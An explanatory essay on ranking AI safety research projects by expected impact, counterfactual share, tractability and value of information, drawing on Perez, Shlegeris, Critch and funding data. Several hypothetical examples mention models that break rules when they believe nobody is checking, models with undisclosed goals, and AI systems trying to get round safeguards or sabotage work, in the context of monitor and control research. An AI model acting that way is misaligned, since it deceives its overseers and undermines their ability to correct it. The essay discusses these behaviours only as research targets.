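# Choosing AI safety research projects: expected impact and the place of a larger plan

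## What prioritising AI safety research involves

AI safety research aims to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious unintended harm. Researchers and funders have more ideas than they can pursue, so they have to rank them. Prioritising a project means judging in advance how much good it would do compared with other uses of the same time or money.

Suppose a researcher has six months free and three projects in mind. She could build a test of whether a language model behaves better when it can detect that it is being tested. She could train a small detector that reads a model's internal activity and raises an alarm when the model pursues a goal it has not disclosed. Or she could study mathematically the conditions under which an artificial agent would let its operators change its goals. She would almost certainly finish the test, and a few companies might use it for a year or two.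 The detector may not work. The mathematics will probably produce nothing useful, but if it succeeds, it could matter for every system built afterwards. A funder with one grant and three applicants faces much the same choice.

A researcher might first ask which project has the highest expected impact, which is the average of a project's possible effects, weighted by their probabilities. A project with a one in ten chance of preventing fifty serious incidents, and otherwise preventing none, has an expected impact of five incidents prevented. By this measure, it is better than a project that is certain to prevent three.

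She might also ask whether it matters if a project is part of a larger plan. The detector may be worth more if somebody else is working out what a company should do when the alarm goes off. People in the field disagree about whether she should turn down any project, however clever, if nobody can explain how it would lead to safe AI.

### The main kinds of research

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual catalogue from the research group Arb Research, covers technical work that aims to stop future AI systems from having large unintended bad effects. It leaves out misuse, policy and most work on restraining what AI systems can do. Four kinds of technical work will come up repeatedly:

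- **Theory of agents** (often "agent foundations"): researchers look for exact mathematical accounts of ideas such as agency and decision-making, which a plan for controlling a very capable system might need.
- **Interpretability**: researchers study the inside of a trained model to find out what it computes and how.
- **Evaluations**: researchers test what a model is able to do and what it tends to do.
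- **Oversight**: researchers devise ways to supervise systems whose work people cannot easily check, for example by having two models argue opposite sides, using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, or monitoring the reasoning that a model writes out.

Other researchers study how companies and governments should handle AI. In *Optimizing AI Safety Research*, a Future of Life Institute interview from around 2018, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt counted prioritisation as part of this "strategy" work because it helps steer people and money towards neglected work.

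The 2025 catalogue has about 800 links under dozens of headings, which gives some idea of the range of choices. It is more useful as an overview of the field than as a count of the work in it. Its compilers spent about two hours on each entry and admit that they mostly capture work that people can already write papers about. A commenter from AE Studio reported that the entry on the company's work listed papers under titles that do not exist.

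### From a finding to lower risk

The test for models that notice when somebody is testing them could help prevent an accident through a chain of events. First, researchers find that a widely used model breaks its rules more often when it believes nobody is checking. Somebody with power over AI systems then has to act on the finding. A developer might add the test to its checks before release, or a government might require it. This has to change a system or a decision, for example by leading the developer to retrain the model or postpone its release. Finally, that change has to prevent an accident that would otherwise have happened.

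If any step between the finding and a safer model fails, the finding lowers no risk, however good the science. The developer might never read the paper. It might read it but release the model anyway because a competitor is about to release one. Or it might retrain the model until it passes the test, while the behaviour persists in situations the test does not cover.

Evaluations depend on the middle of this chain more than most research does. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* describes them as arguably not safety work at all but a useful input to it. A test does not make a model safer by itself. It helps when companies and regulators learn from it which precautions they already need, and then act on what they learn.

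Michael Dickens, who surveyed parts of the field for the think tank Rethink Priorities, thinks it neglects the work of getting recommendations adopted. He argues that technical and policy research reduce risk only when governments and AI companies act on the recommendations, so someone has to draft the legal clauses and brief the officials. In his report's summary, he quickly estimates that this work gets less than a tenth of the money that research gets. I would not rely on the exact fraction, because Dickens writes that he did not seriously try to measure either amount, and he has no background in policy.

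The same project can have a different expected impact depending on who carries it out. A researcher inside an AI company may only have to persuade a colleague who trains the models, whereas an academic with the same result has to reach a company that has no obligation to listen.

### Why nobody can simply check the results

In many fields, people can learn which projects worked by looking at what happened. Road engineers can compare crashes before and after they install a barrier, because crashes are common. AI safety researchers, however, are most concerned about a catastrophe that would happen at most once, probably involving systems that do not exist yet.

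If a project lowered the chance of such a catastrophe from 10 per cent to 9.9 per cent, that would be an enormous achievement for six months of work. Out of a thousand possible histories, ninety-nine would end in catastrophe instead of a hundred. People would live through only one of those histories, and they would have no way to tell whether the project had changed its outcome. Even if things went well, hundreds of other projects would have a claim to some of the credit.

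Researchers can measure some of a project's effects. For example, they can measure how often outsiders trick a model into giving forbidden answers, and whether a new defence lowers that rate. They can also check whether a company adopted a method or a regulator cited a finding. But they can rarely observe whether the resulting change to a system or decision makes disaster less likely.

The effect of safety research on risk is hard to measure, so people use things they can count. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compares five AI companies with six American universities, and measures the impact of their safety and reliability research by total citations. Anthropic and OpenAI rank highest, followed by Google DeepMind, and all three are far ahead of the universities. Citations are decent evidence of whose papers other researchers read, but weak evidence of whether the work reduces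 risk, because a citation shows only that somebody mentioned it. A method that a company builds into its training may earn no citations, and a famous paper may not change any decisions. The number of publications is an even worse guide, since it doesn't show that anyone read them.

Funders have the same trouble. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest philanthropic funder in the field. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports the dollars the funder has committed, and calls them a proxy for finding many opportunities that its staff are excited about. But grantmakers are excited about these opportunities before the research has started, so their excitement can't reflect its results.

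Measurability can also influence the choice of project. The Future of Life Institute interview describes a mathematical model by Cotton-Barratt's colleague Max Dalton of how extra money and people turn into progress on a safety problem. Technical projects fitted the model best because their feedback was clearer. Spending on strategy or ethics might be vital, but its effect was harder to quantify. A funder who relied on such a model alone would come to favour the projects that are easiest to model.

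### Theories of change and research agendas

People can't yet see whether a piece of research will lead to a better outcome in the world, so they argue about the steps by which it is supposed to do so. An account of these steps is called a theory of change. For example, the theory of change in *Pragmatic interpretability*, an entry on the website of the catalogue Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, is that researchers apply lightweight interpretability tools to concrete problems, quickly develop ways to monitor and control models, and thereby have a measurable effect on problems such as detecting hidden goals. The entry estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff do this work.

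From this theory of change, the researcher with the detector would know to check whether it finds hidden goals that other methods miss. She would not know which company will run the detector or what the company will do after an alarm. Most short theories of change have gaps like these, and one of the main disputes about larger plans is how much the gaps should count against a project.

A research agenda is a set of projects chosen because together they serve one stated goal. In AI control, for example, researchers assume that an early powerful AI system may be trying to get round its safeguards, and ask how people could still get useful work out of it while preventing sabotage. The projects in this agenda make each other more valuable. One might build a monitor for suspicious actions, another might attack that monitor, and a third might work out which tasks are too risky to delegate.

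Papers under the same heading in a catalogue can share a topic without contributing to any common result, so a heading is not necessarily an agenda in this sense. For example, the 2025 review introduces its section on "model psychology" as a collection of things that people happen to be doing.

### Working backward and working forward

Backward chaining means choosing projects by starting from the goal and asking what it requires. Forward chaining means starting from what looks workable now and asking later what it is good for. In the interview *How I select alignment research projects*, Perez describes doing both as a researcher at Anthropic and calls them "top-down" and "bottom-up".

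His example of working backward is adversarial robustness, a model's resistance to deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. He expected that people would soon be able to trick models into doing serious damage, so he decided the problem needed solving and then looked for an approach. His example of working forward is a small project on whether models know that they are being tested. He thought of a question to ask a model, tried it, and saw something interesting. He had a rough idea that others cared about the subject, but he had not ranked it against anything else. After about a day of such experiments, he writes up the results and a motivation for the project, and asks colleagues whether to continue.

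When a test takes a few hours, Perez loses little time on a wrong guess, which is a good part of the case for his bottom-up method. He warns that purely bottom-up work is likely to suit junior researchers less well unless a mentor gives them a good direction. In practice he mixes bottom-up and top-down work. Robustness was a top-down goal, but experiments determined whether to retrain the model, put a monitor around it or use signals from inside it.

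In computer science, both terms describe ways of searching for a path from a starting point to a goal. *Forward, Backward and Interleaved Chaining*, a Middlesex University lecture note, recommends searching forward when there are few ways to proceed from the start and many ways to reach the goal, and backward when the opposite is true. A program can also alternate between the two.

The rule gives limited guidance in AI safety. Researchers could run a great many experiments tomorrow, which favours working backward from the goal. But working backward is hard because nobody knows how many routes lead to safe advanced AI, or what the last steps of any of them look like. Researchers can also easily pick a project because it looks enjoyable and write the backward chain afterwards, so a tidy theory of change does not show that they chose the project by working backward.

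### Who makes the choices

Individual researchers choose experiments, as Perez does, but usually from a range that somebody else has narrowed. Teams inside AI companies choose with their employer's next models in mind. Philanthropic funders decide which groups can hire. Government programmes often name the topics. For example, AI Forge, run by the American agencies DARPA and NSF, funds university-led research on interpretability, control, robustness and assurance. One-year awards in its current cycle are about $1.5 million. These groups overlap. The backers of the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, a pooled fund of over £27 million, include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft.

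Few people work on AI safety, though the number depends on whom one counts. Organisations known for AI safety work had roughly 600 full-time-equivalent technical staff in 2025 and about 500 people in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work, up from perhaps 300 and 100 in 2022. Those figures leave out many academics and company employees who do relevant work but don't call it AI safety. The 2025 *Shallow review* reports more than 500 people working on a single activity, adjusting models' behaviour by further training, which most of the big companies do partly for commercial reasons.

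Money has grown faster. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and in September 2026 it was on track for more than $1 billion for the year. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) puts the largest funders side by side:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
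| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |

Manifund warns that many of these numbers are best guesses. Its 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is higher than the funder's own because it includes all the grants from two funds, and some of those grants fall outside the three categories above. The totals for all thirteen listed funders are about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, with some double counting where one funder gives through another. These totals exclude what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

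Very few people direct this money. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, says a new AI grantmaker would likely direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. A recruiter has reason to make the job sound important, but the funder's budget makes the claim believable. Coefficient Giving says staff time is now the main limit on its growth, and it still expects to turn down good proposals.

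## How much a project would matter if it succeeded

The payoff if successful is how much better things would be if a project achieved its aim. Suppose the researcher with six months free builds a working detector of undisclosed goals. AI companies still may not use it. If there is a one in five chance that they adopt it and so prevent fifty serious incidents, and otherwise it prevents none, the payoff is an average of ten incidents prevented.

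Expected impact also takes account of the chance that the project fails:

expected impact = p × V + (1 − p) × F

Here p is the chance that the project succeeds, V is its payoff if it succeeds, and F is its effect if it fails. F may be positive if the researcher learns something useful, or negative if she misleads people. If the detector has a 30 per cent chance of working and a failed attempt has no effect, its expected impact is three incidents prevented.

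The size of the payoff depends on what she counts as success. If the project succeeds only when companies adopt the detector, the payoff rises from ten incidents to fifty, but the chance of success falls from 30 per cent to 6 per cent, so the expected impact is still three. Anyone who ranks projects by payoff can move a favourite up the list just by defining success more ambitiously. The comparison is fair only if success is judged at the same stage for every project, such as the end of the research.

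An interesting result can have almost no impact. If a model solved arithmetic problems better when they were written in rhyme, plenty of people would read a paper about it, but the finding might not change any decision about AI.

The importance of the problem a proposal names is a poor guide to how much the project would matter if it succeeded. Suppose AI models' undisclosed goals would cause a hundred serious incidents, and a project built a detector for such goals that worked only on small models made for experiments. If the detector prevented 0.5% of the incidents, that would be half an incident on average.

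### The best-case question

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris once asked another researcher how their project, if it "went as well as it could possibly go", would make powerful AI systems easier to align, that is, easier to get to do what people intend. The researcher said they hadn't really thought about that, and Shlegeris concluded that this made the work less useful. He later explained that the answer need only persuade the person doing the research. People still disagree about whether every project should have such an answer.

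A project's expected impact can't be higher than its impact in the best case. Suppose the researcher is also considering a study of how politely models refuse requests, and she thinks it would prevent one incident at best. The detector is expected to prevent three, so it would be the better choice even if the politeness study were certain to succeed. She can therefore reject the study without estimating its chance of success. She still needs a rough idea of what else she could do with the six months, but if a project's best case is close to nothing, almost any alternative will be better.

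This question is much less useful for choosing among the remaining projects. A plan to prove mathematically that all future AI systems will be safe would matter enormously if it succeeded, but it may have no realistic chance of success.

Before committing to a project, Perez often writes two pages on the problem, a possible solution and the experiments he would run, and sends them to people whose judgement he respects. He finds that the most relevant comment at that stage is often that the project wouldn't be that important even if it were extremely successful. He says people at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, are especially good at giving this kind of feedback. A researcher who hears this about a two-page proposal loses much less work than one who hears it six months into the project.

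In *How (not) to choose a research project*, Garrett, Chu and Johannes describe their plan to develop a better version of information theory when they were newcomers on a training programme for AI safety researchers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, asked for a concrete example of how this would solve alignment. They didn't have a good example, so they dropped the project and went back to choosing one.

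### Hamming, Heilmeier and short checklists

Scientists were asking each other similar questions long before AI safety was a field. In *You and Your Research* (1986), a talk at Bell Communications Research, the mathematician Richard Hamming discussed why so few scientists make significant contributions. At Bell Labs, he had started eating lunch with the chemists and asking them what the important problems in their field were, and later which important problems they were working on. Eventually he asked why they were doing work that they thought was neither important nor likely to lead to anything important, and after that he had to eat with other people.

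People in AI safety still talk about "the Hamming question", but Hamming and Shlegeris meant slightly different things by importance. Hamming said that time travel was not an important problem, despite its enormous consequences, because nobody had a reasonable way to attack it. His notion of importance combines payoff with tractability, which is how much progress extra work would produce, while the best-case question leaves out tractability.

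George Heilmeier kept the two apart. He ran DARPA, the American military research agency, from 1975 to 1977, and DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* lists eight questions that the agency still uses to assess proposed programmes:

1. What are you trying to do, in words free of jargon?
2. How do people do it today, and what limits them?
3. What is new in your approach, and why should it work?
4. Who will care if it succeeds, and what will change for them?
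5. What could go wrong?
6. How much money does it need?
7. When will it be finished?
8. Which tests, midway and at the end, will show whether it is working?

The fourth question is about payoff, and Shlegeris's question is much the same with a particular goal filled in. The wording of Heilmeier's list varies. Murray Wiki's *Heilmeier Catechism*, on a Caltech website, has seven questions that Heilmeier "was purported to have asked", one of which covers both risks and payoffs.

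Garrett and colleagues list twelve rules of thumb for people starting out in AI safety. Only a couple are directly about payoff: working on something that helps if alignment turns out to be hard, and preferring work that makes other alignment research easier. Most of the others are about learning quickly, such as by running experiments that produce a lot of information rather than a single yes or no, and choosing projects that teach something even if the original idea is wrong. Garrett and colleagues also advise beginners to work on something they enjoy, and to take it seriously when a listener says the project makes no sense.

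Perez is wary of a project if each round of experiments takes more than a day, or if it takes a month to get to the first one. But he allows exceptions for very good ideas. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers, may have been one. He thinks it plausibly took skilled staff many months to set up.

It makes more sense to ask the best-case question first and use the rest of such a list only on the projects that pass than to give one point for each item. Under a points system, a project that is quick, cheap, enjoyable and easy to explain, with a good mentor, would get five points out of six even if its success would make no difference to anyone. Expected impact is the payoff multiplied by the chance of success, so high scores on the other items cannot make up for a payoff of zero.

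### Do payoffs differ more than chances of success?

Some people would go further and rank projects mainly by payoff. They argue that payoffs differ far more between projects than chances of success do, that people can see these differences in advance, and that researchers neglect them.

If a researcher ignores projects with less than a 5 per cent chance of success, the chances of the rest can differ by at most a factor of twenty, but there is no such limit on how much their payoffs can differ. However, more ambitious projects are usually harder. If one project would matter a hundred times as much as another but is a hundredth as likely to succeed, choosing it does not increase her expected impact.

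People who expect enormous differences between projects often describe payoffs as heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are common enough for a few cases to make up a large part of the total. More exactly, the chance of exceeding a given value falls more slowly than exponentially as that value grows. Wealth is distributed this way, unlike height, which varies much less from person to person.

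Projects can differ greatly in impact when impact is the product of several factors. Suppose there are four: the seriousness of the problem, the share of it that the project solves, the number of AI systems that use the solution, and the number of years they use it. For simplicity, let each factor be either 1 or 10, with equal probability and independently of the others. Impact then ranges from 1 to 10,000. On average, one project in sixteen reaches 10,000, and these projects account for 68 per cent of the total impact. If the factors were added instead, the same projects would account for only 11 per cent.

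Nobody has measured the payoffs of AI safety projects, so the evidence comes from other things, such as citations of scientific papers. Citations are very unequal, but statisticians disagree about the shape of their distribution. *Collection of existing material on 'impact being heavy-tailed'* (Daniel, 2019) quotes an analysis which found that citations could equally follow a power law or a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values form a bell curve. It also notes a study that claims to settle the matter in favour of a power law with an even heavier tail.

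For choosing projects, the spread of the distribution matters as much as its type. In a log-normal distribution, the top 1 per cent of cases hold about 9 per cent of the total if the standard deviation of the logarithm is 1, and about 37 per cent if it is 2. For comparison, *How much does performance differ between people?* (Max Daniel and Benjamin Todd, 2021) reports a meta-analysis in which the top 1 per cent of workers in jobs such as cook or mail carrier account for 3 to 3.7 per cent of output.

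Todd has argued that if some solutions achieve a hundred times more than others per year of effort, finding them matters a lot. *Critique of the notion that impact follows a power law* is broadly sympathetic to maximising impact but disputes the claim that approaches differ hugely in impact.

Kokotajlo (2020) argues that the usual reasons for expecting a few interventions to do vastly more good than the rest are also reasons to expect a few to do vastly more damage. A safety project can do damage even when it works as intended, for example by letting a company release a dangerous system sooner. Success can therefore have a negative payoff, and an estimate that counts only its benefits will be too high.

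### Can people see the differences in advance?

Lottery tickets have extremely unequal payoffs, but it would be silly to spend a week choosing one because they all look the same before the draw. Research projects could be partly like this, with a few turning out to matter enormously although nobody could have predicted which. Differences in payoff are relevant to choosing a project only to the extent that the person choosing could reasonably predict them.

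In the example with four factors, suppose the researcher can judge how serious the problem is and how much of it her project would solve, but knows nothing about adoption or how long the solution will last. Her predicted payoffs range from about 30 to about 3,000, so the best project looks a hundred times as good as the worst, although the actual payoffs differ by up to ten thousand times. If she could judge none of the factors, she would predict a payoff of 915 for every project.

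*How much does performance differ between people?* is about workers rather than projects, but it draws the same distinction. Daniel and Todd became a little less confident that performance judged in advance is often extremely heavy-tailed, and they think the common arguments for this often reach that conclusion too quickly. They still believe there are large, partly predictable differences, and that it's often reasonable to act on them.

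A project can turn out to be useful in ways that nobody predicted. Perez gives an example from his internship at DeepMind, where he worked with Geoffrey Irving. They wanted hard questions whose answers people did not know, so they could test ways of supervising AI on them. Perez searched through questions that people had typed into Google and found them rather dull. A colleague suggested having a language model write the questions, and right after the meeting she sent him some excellent ones. The team changed direction within the week, and the project eventually became a paper on using one language model to find inputs that make another misbehave.

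If somebody had asked Perez at the start for his best case, he would presumably have described a good set of test questions and missed the use that the work ended up having. But he was already working on a problem that mattered for safety, so an unexpected use was more likely to help with safety too. The best case can be even harder to foresee in pure mathematics. Mathematicians studied prime numbers for centuries before anyone based a widely used form of encryption on them in the 1970s, and the early ones would not have named that use if asked for their best case.

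A funder who mistakes unfamiliar projects for unimportant ones can do worse than chance. In the same example, a lottery among all the projects would give an average payoff of 915. If the funder rejects every project worth 10,000 because it looks too strange and picks at random from the rest, the average falls to 309. To beat the lottery, the funder would have to pick a project worth 1,000, the next highest value, almost every time.

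Experienced people misjudge projects too, or at least their praise is easy to misread. Before their information theory project, Garrett and colleagues planned to find exact mathematical definitions for intuitive concepts, starting with simple ones such as roundness. Their mentor, John Wentworth, called the plan the best he had heard yet. They later decided it was a silly thing to work on. According to a coded footnote, Wentworth had praised it because it was among the first projects in their group that he had looked at, and the others were even worse.

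They had also tried to start with the single most important problem in alignment, but couldn't tell which it was without doing some research first. They now recommend choosing a set of very important problems and working on whichever one the researcher has a clever idea for. This seems a sensible way to use rough estimates of payoff. A beginner can often tell a pointless project from a potentially important one, but can't reliably rank ten potentially important ones.

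### Do researchers neglect payoff?

Hamming thought that the average scientist spends almost all his time on problems he believes are unimportant. If that were true of AI safety researchers, spending a few minutes on the best-case question could improve a lot of careers. But people often enter this field to prevent a disaster, so they have more reason than most scientists to have asked it already. Shlegeris found it a little surprising that somebody could beat the average in AI safety just by trying to do useful work, but his impression was that people who choose problems by how important they would be to solve are still noticeably more effective.

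Perez describes the opposite mistake in many junior researchers, who spend a month reading about alignment, find a clever criticism of every idea, and lose the motivation to try any of them. For them, further questions about importance might do more harm than an afternoon of experiments.

All of this evidence is anecdotal. It is still a good reason for a researcher to ask how much her own project would matter if it succeeded, since asking takes almost no effort. It is much weaker support for the claim that the field as a whole neglects payoff, and so for ranking projects by payoff alone.

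### Critch's scores for research areas

The AI researcher Andrew Critch made an early attempt to compare the benefits of research across the field. His *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020) gave each of ten areas a score out of ten. By existential safety he means preventing AI from posing risks at least as grave as human extinction.

The helpfulness score reflects how people are likely to use contributions to an area, and whether that would reduce such risks. Educational value is how much more effective a researcher who cares about these risks would become by learning about the area. Neglect is how far technical progress falls short of what Critch thinks the world needs. He calls the scores entirely subjective, and he essentially didn't defer to other researchers when making them.

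| Area | What researchers work on | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Forecast neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness | Systems that cope with conditions unlike their training | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent foundations | Mathematical theory of agents | 3 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Agents that learn by interacting with each other | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
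| Preference learning | Systems that learn what people want | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Side-effect minimisation | Systems that avoid unwanted side effects | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Human–robot interaction | How people and machines deal with each other | 6 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Interpretability | How models reach their outputs | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Fairness | Decisions that treat people fairly | 6 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
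| Computational social choice | Algorithms for group decisions | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability | Ways to hold AI and its makers to account | 8 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Critch's helpfulness score describes typical contributions to an area rather than the success of one project, so it does not quite measure payoff if successful. A researcher gets some of the educational value even when her project fails, so educational value belongs in F as well as in V. Because the scale stops at ten, it cannot show that one area is a thousand times as helpful as another, so the table cannot be used to test whether payoffs are heavy-tailed.

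The high scores for interpretability and accountability reflect Critch's view that governments find it hard to demand something of AI companies if nobody knows how to do it. Researchers can therefore help by showing early that a demand is feasible. If the necessary method is ten years away rather than one, a company can more easily claim that the demand is unreasonable.

Critch gives robustness a low score because he assumes that a company releases a system once it reaches a certain level of reliability. Better research then brings the release forward without making the released system any more reliable. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested that companies instead weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed. If they release a system once the combination is good enough, better robustness research leads to systems that are slower but more reliable. Critch answered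 that reliability matters so much in these decisions that he could treat it as the only factor. The two could therefore agree on what a robustness project would discover and still disagree about how much it would matter.

They also disagreed about alignment research as a whole. Critch thought it generally unhelpful to existential safety, because it would speed up the release of powerful systems and leave less time for treaties. Christiano saw a direct benefit, because systems are less likely to do things nobody wants if developers have better control over what those systems try to do. Such a disagreement between two experienced researchers makes it hard to believe that everyone can see large differences in payoff in advance.

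Some of the areas have changed roughly as Critch expected. He forecast that preference learning would not be neglected at all by 2030, and AI companies now routinely use it to train their chatbots. He expected one of the largest falls in neglect in interpretability, which now receives public money through programmes such as AI Forge. He expected little change in agent foundations, and guessed that about half of the world's progress there came from one small organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It has since turned mainly to policy and public communication. These changes fit his forecasts but do not confirm them, because he defined neglect by technical progress rather than by money or staff.

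The list has also become incomplete. Perez recalls that few alignment researchers were working on language models around the time GPT-3 came out in 2020. In the same interview, Mikita Balesni, of the AI safety organisation Apollo, says that people starting a project now have to read about AI control and evaluations, among other work. A student choosing from Critch's list in 2020 would not have found either as a separate area, because Critch scored only topics that already had groups working on them.

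## Chance of success, other people's work and timing

A project with an enormous payoff can still be a poor choice if it will almost certainly fail, or if somebody else is about to do it anyway. To allow for this, a researcher can multiply the payoff by the chance of success, and then by the share of the payoff that would not have happened without her. She subtracts any harm she expects the project to do, and divides by its cost:

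expected impact per unit of cost = (V × p × s − H) / C

V is the payoff and p is the chance of success, as before. The counterfactual share, s, is 0 if everything would have happened without her and 1 if nothing would. H is the expected harm, and C is the cost in months or dollars. For simplicity, the formula assumes that a failed project brings no benefits.

Suppose a researcher is choosing among three projects that cost the same and do no harm. Project A is a mathematical theory of how to keep a very capable agent under control. Project B is a test that other groups are also building. Project C is a modest monitoring tool that companies want and nobody else plans to make. Each project's payoff is the number of serious incidents it would prevent.

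| Project | Payoff | Chance of success | Counterfactual share | Payoff × chance | Full product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 2% | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| B | 10 | 50% | 0.2 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| C | 3 | 80% | 0.9 | 2.4 | 2.16 |

By payoff alone, the order is A, B, C. If she also considers the chance of success, it becomes B, C, A. Multiplying all the factors gives C, A, B. Project B drops from first to last because other people would have provided four fifths of its benefit anyway.

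A small change in the estimates could put A ahead of C. If A had a 3 per cent chance of success instead of 2 per cent, its score would be 2.7, higher than C's, and few people can tell those two chances apart. The time each project takes could also change the order. If C took nine months and A took six, A would prevent 0.30 incidents a month and C only 0.24.

Perez points out that every project has a fixed overhead, such as keeping up with the papers, the code and the meetings. He thinks a first-time researcher who spends 20 hours a week on a project contributes close to nothing, while one who spends 30 hours contributes about ten useful hours. Two half-time projects can therefore produce much less than one full-time project.

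### What would have happened anyway

If one researcher doesn't produce a result, another group will usually produce it later. Suppose project B's result would stay useful for five years, and another group would publish the same result a year after the researcher does. She would add one year of use out of five, which gives a counterfactual share of 0.2.

Her share also depends on what the other group does next. If they hear early that she is building the test, they can work on something else, and both projects get done. Perez recommends a half-hour conversation with anyone who seems to be doing the same work. He finds that they are almost always solving a somewhat different problem. If the problem is the same and they have already made progress, he would join them or switch to another area.

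Perez's written guide, *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, also treats being beaten to a result as a minor problem, because the two groups can check their findings against each other and the slower one can move on to a newer question. But Perez also said that overlap would become more common if the field grew, and it has grown a lot. John Wentworth objects that Perez's way of choosing projects tends to produce work that somebody else would have done anyway.

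### The average researcher and the next one

If 1,000 researcher-years of work would give people a 50 per cent chance of solving some problem, each year of work adds a 1 in 2,000 chance on average. This average impact may differ from a newcomer's marginal impact, which is the effect of adding one more researcher to what others are already doing.

Cotton-Barratt has a simple model of why these differ. It covers problems, such as building an economical fusion reactor, that people need to solve only once and whose difficulty they can't estimate even to the nearest factor of ten. In the model, a problem's difficulty is the fixed amount of work needed to solve it, and people get nothing until they have done all of that work.

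If nobody knows how much work a problem needs, a reasonable starting point is to treat every doubling of total work as equally likely to bring the solution. If people believe the problem needs between 100 and 10,000 researcher-years, that range contains about 6.6 doublings, so each has about a 15 per cent chance of bringing the solution. Going from 100 to 200 takes 100 researcher-years, while going from 800 to 1,600 takes 800 for the same 15 per cent chance.

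More generally, if the difficulty lies between x and y, the chance of success by the time people have done z units of work is

P(z) = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

This is what people mean by logarithmic returns. The chance that one more unit of work brings success is the slope of this curve, or 1 / (z × ln(y/x)), so doubling the work already done halves the chance that the next unit brings success. In the example, P(1,000) is 50 per cent, but the next researcher-year adds a 1 in 4,600 chance, less than half the average of 1 in 2,000 for the first 1,000 researcher-years.

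That calculation is for someone planning the whole effort in advance. A researcher who arrives after 1,000 researcher-years of failed work also knows that the problem needs more work than that. This rules out the easier part of the range, so the bottom of the fraction becomes z × ln(y/z), and her chance rises to 1 in 2,300. Someone who arrived after only 100 researcher-years had a 1 in 460 chance. With this correction, the chance starts to rise again after about 3,700 researcher-years, but only because the model assumes that 10,000 are certain to be enough, when some problems turn out to be impossible.

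Cotton-Barratt extends the model from single problems to whole research fields. Suppose one field has had 50 researcher-years of work and another has had 500. If doubling all past work would do equal good in both, the next year of work is worth ten times as much in the smaller field. This is the main argument for working on neglected areas. It depends on the two doublings doing equal good, which they may not if the smaller field is small because researchers looked at it and found nothing useful to do.

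The logarithm is a starting point for people who know very little about a problem, and they should drop it when they know more. For example, if part of a task is routine and certain to take 1,000 units of work, the first 999 units cannot finish it. During a pandemic, doubling spending from one million dollars to two million would hardly change the chance of vaccinating the world, but doubling it from one billion to two billion might change it noticeably.

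### Finding out early

Suppose a project would take twelve months and has a 10 per cent chance of success, and the first month can serve as a pilot that shows for certain whether the rest would succeed. The researcher has a 90 per cent chance of stopping after that month, and otherwise works for another eleven. Her expected time on the project falls from 12 months to 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2.1 months, and her chance of success is still 10 per cent.

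How much this helps depends on what else she could do. The value of information is how much learning something before a decision improves that decision on average. Say the project has a 10 per cent chance of success and would prevent 100 incidents if it succeeded, while her usual work reliably prevents one a month. Without a pilot, the project would prevent 10 incidents on average in a year, fewer than the 12 her usual work would prevent. With the pilot, she would continue the project if it was going to succeed and otherwise return to her usual work for the remaining eleven months. That would prevent 19.9 incidents on average, so the information is worth 7.9 incidents. She should therefore spend a month on the pilot, even though she would be right not to commit to the project for the year without it.

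Real pilots can give misleading results. Suppose this one gives a bad result for three in ten of the projects that would have succeeded, and a good result for one in five of those that would have failed. Her chance of success falls to 7 per cent and her expected time on the project rises to 3.75 months. Her chance of success per month of work is still more than twice what it would be without a pilot. But the pilot's result is of no use to her if she would finish the project whatever it showed.

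The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt applies similar reasoning within a project in his essay *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*. He used to do the easy parts first, then reach the hard part and find that he had to scrap the whole plan. He now recommends doing the parts in whatever order reduces uncertainty fastest. In one example, a project needs a twelve-hour task with a 90 per cent chance of success and a two-hour task with a 65 per cent chance. If the researcher starts with the short task, there is a 35 per cent chance that it fails and she can skip the long one. This saves 4.2 hours on average, compared with 0.2 hours if she starts with the long task.

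Steinhardt made little progress for over a year before he adopted this approach, and afterwards finished a project every four months on average. He changed other things too, so his record is only weak evidence for the approach.

He also suggests "cheating" on one part of a system to find out how well the whole could work. The researcher with the detector could first try it on models where she planted the hidden goals herself. If it can't find those, she probably shouldn't spend months collecting more realistic cases.

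Perez's warning about slow experiments follows from the same idea. A researcher who can run a trial overnight can change her plan every morning. He writes in his guide that runs longer than about sixteen hours are almost never worth it for experiments she repeats often. Before training anything, he would send 10 to 100 messages to existing models to see whether the idea has any promise. He also warns about projects that keep making a little progress without producing a clear result. He finds it easier to leave one when he has a better project in mind.

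People can still wrongly give up on an idea after a quick experiment fails. Steinhardt notes that a failed attempt usually tests only a tiny fraction of the ways to carry out an idea, so he tries to find out why it failed before he rules out the rest.

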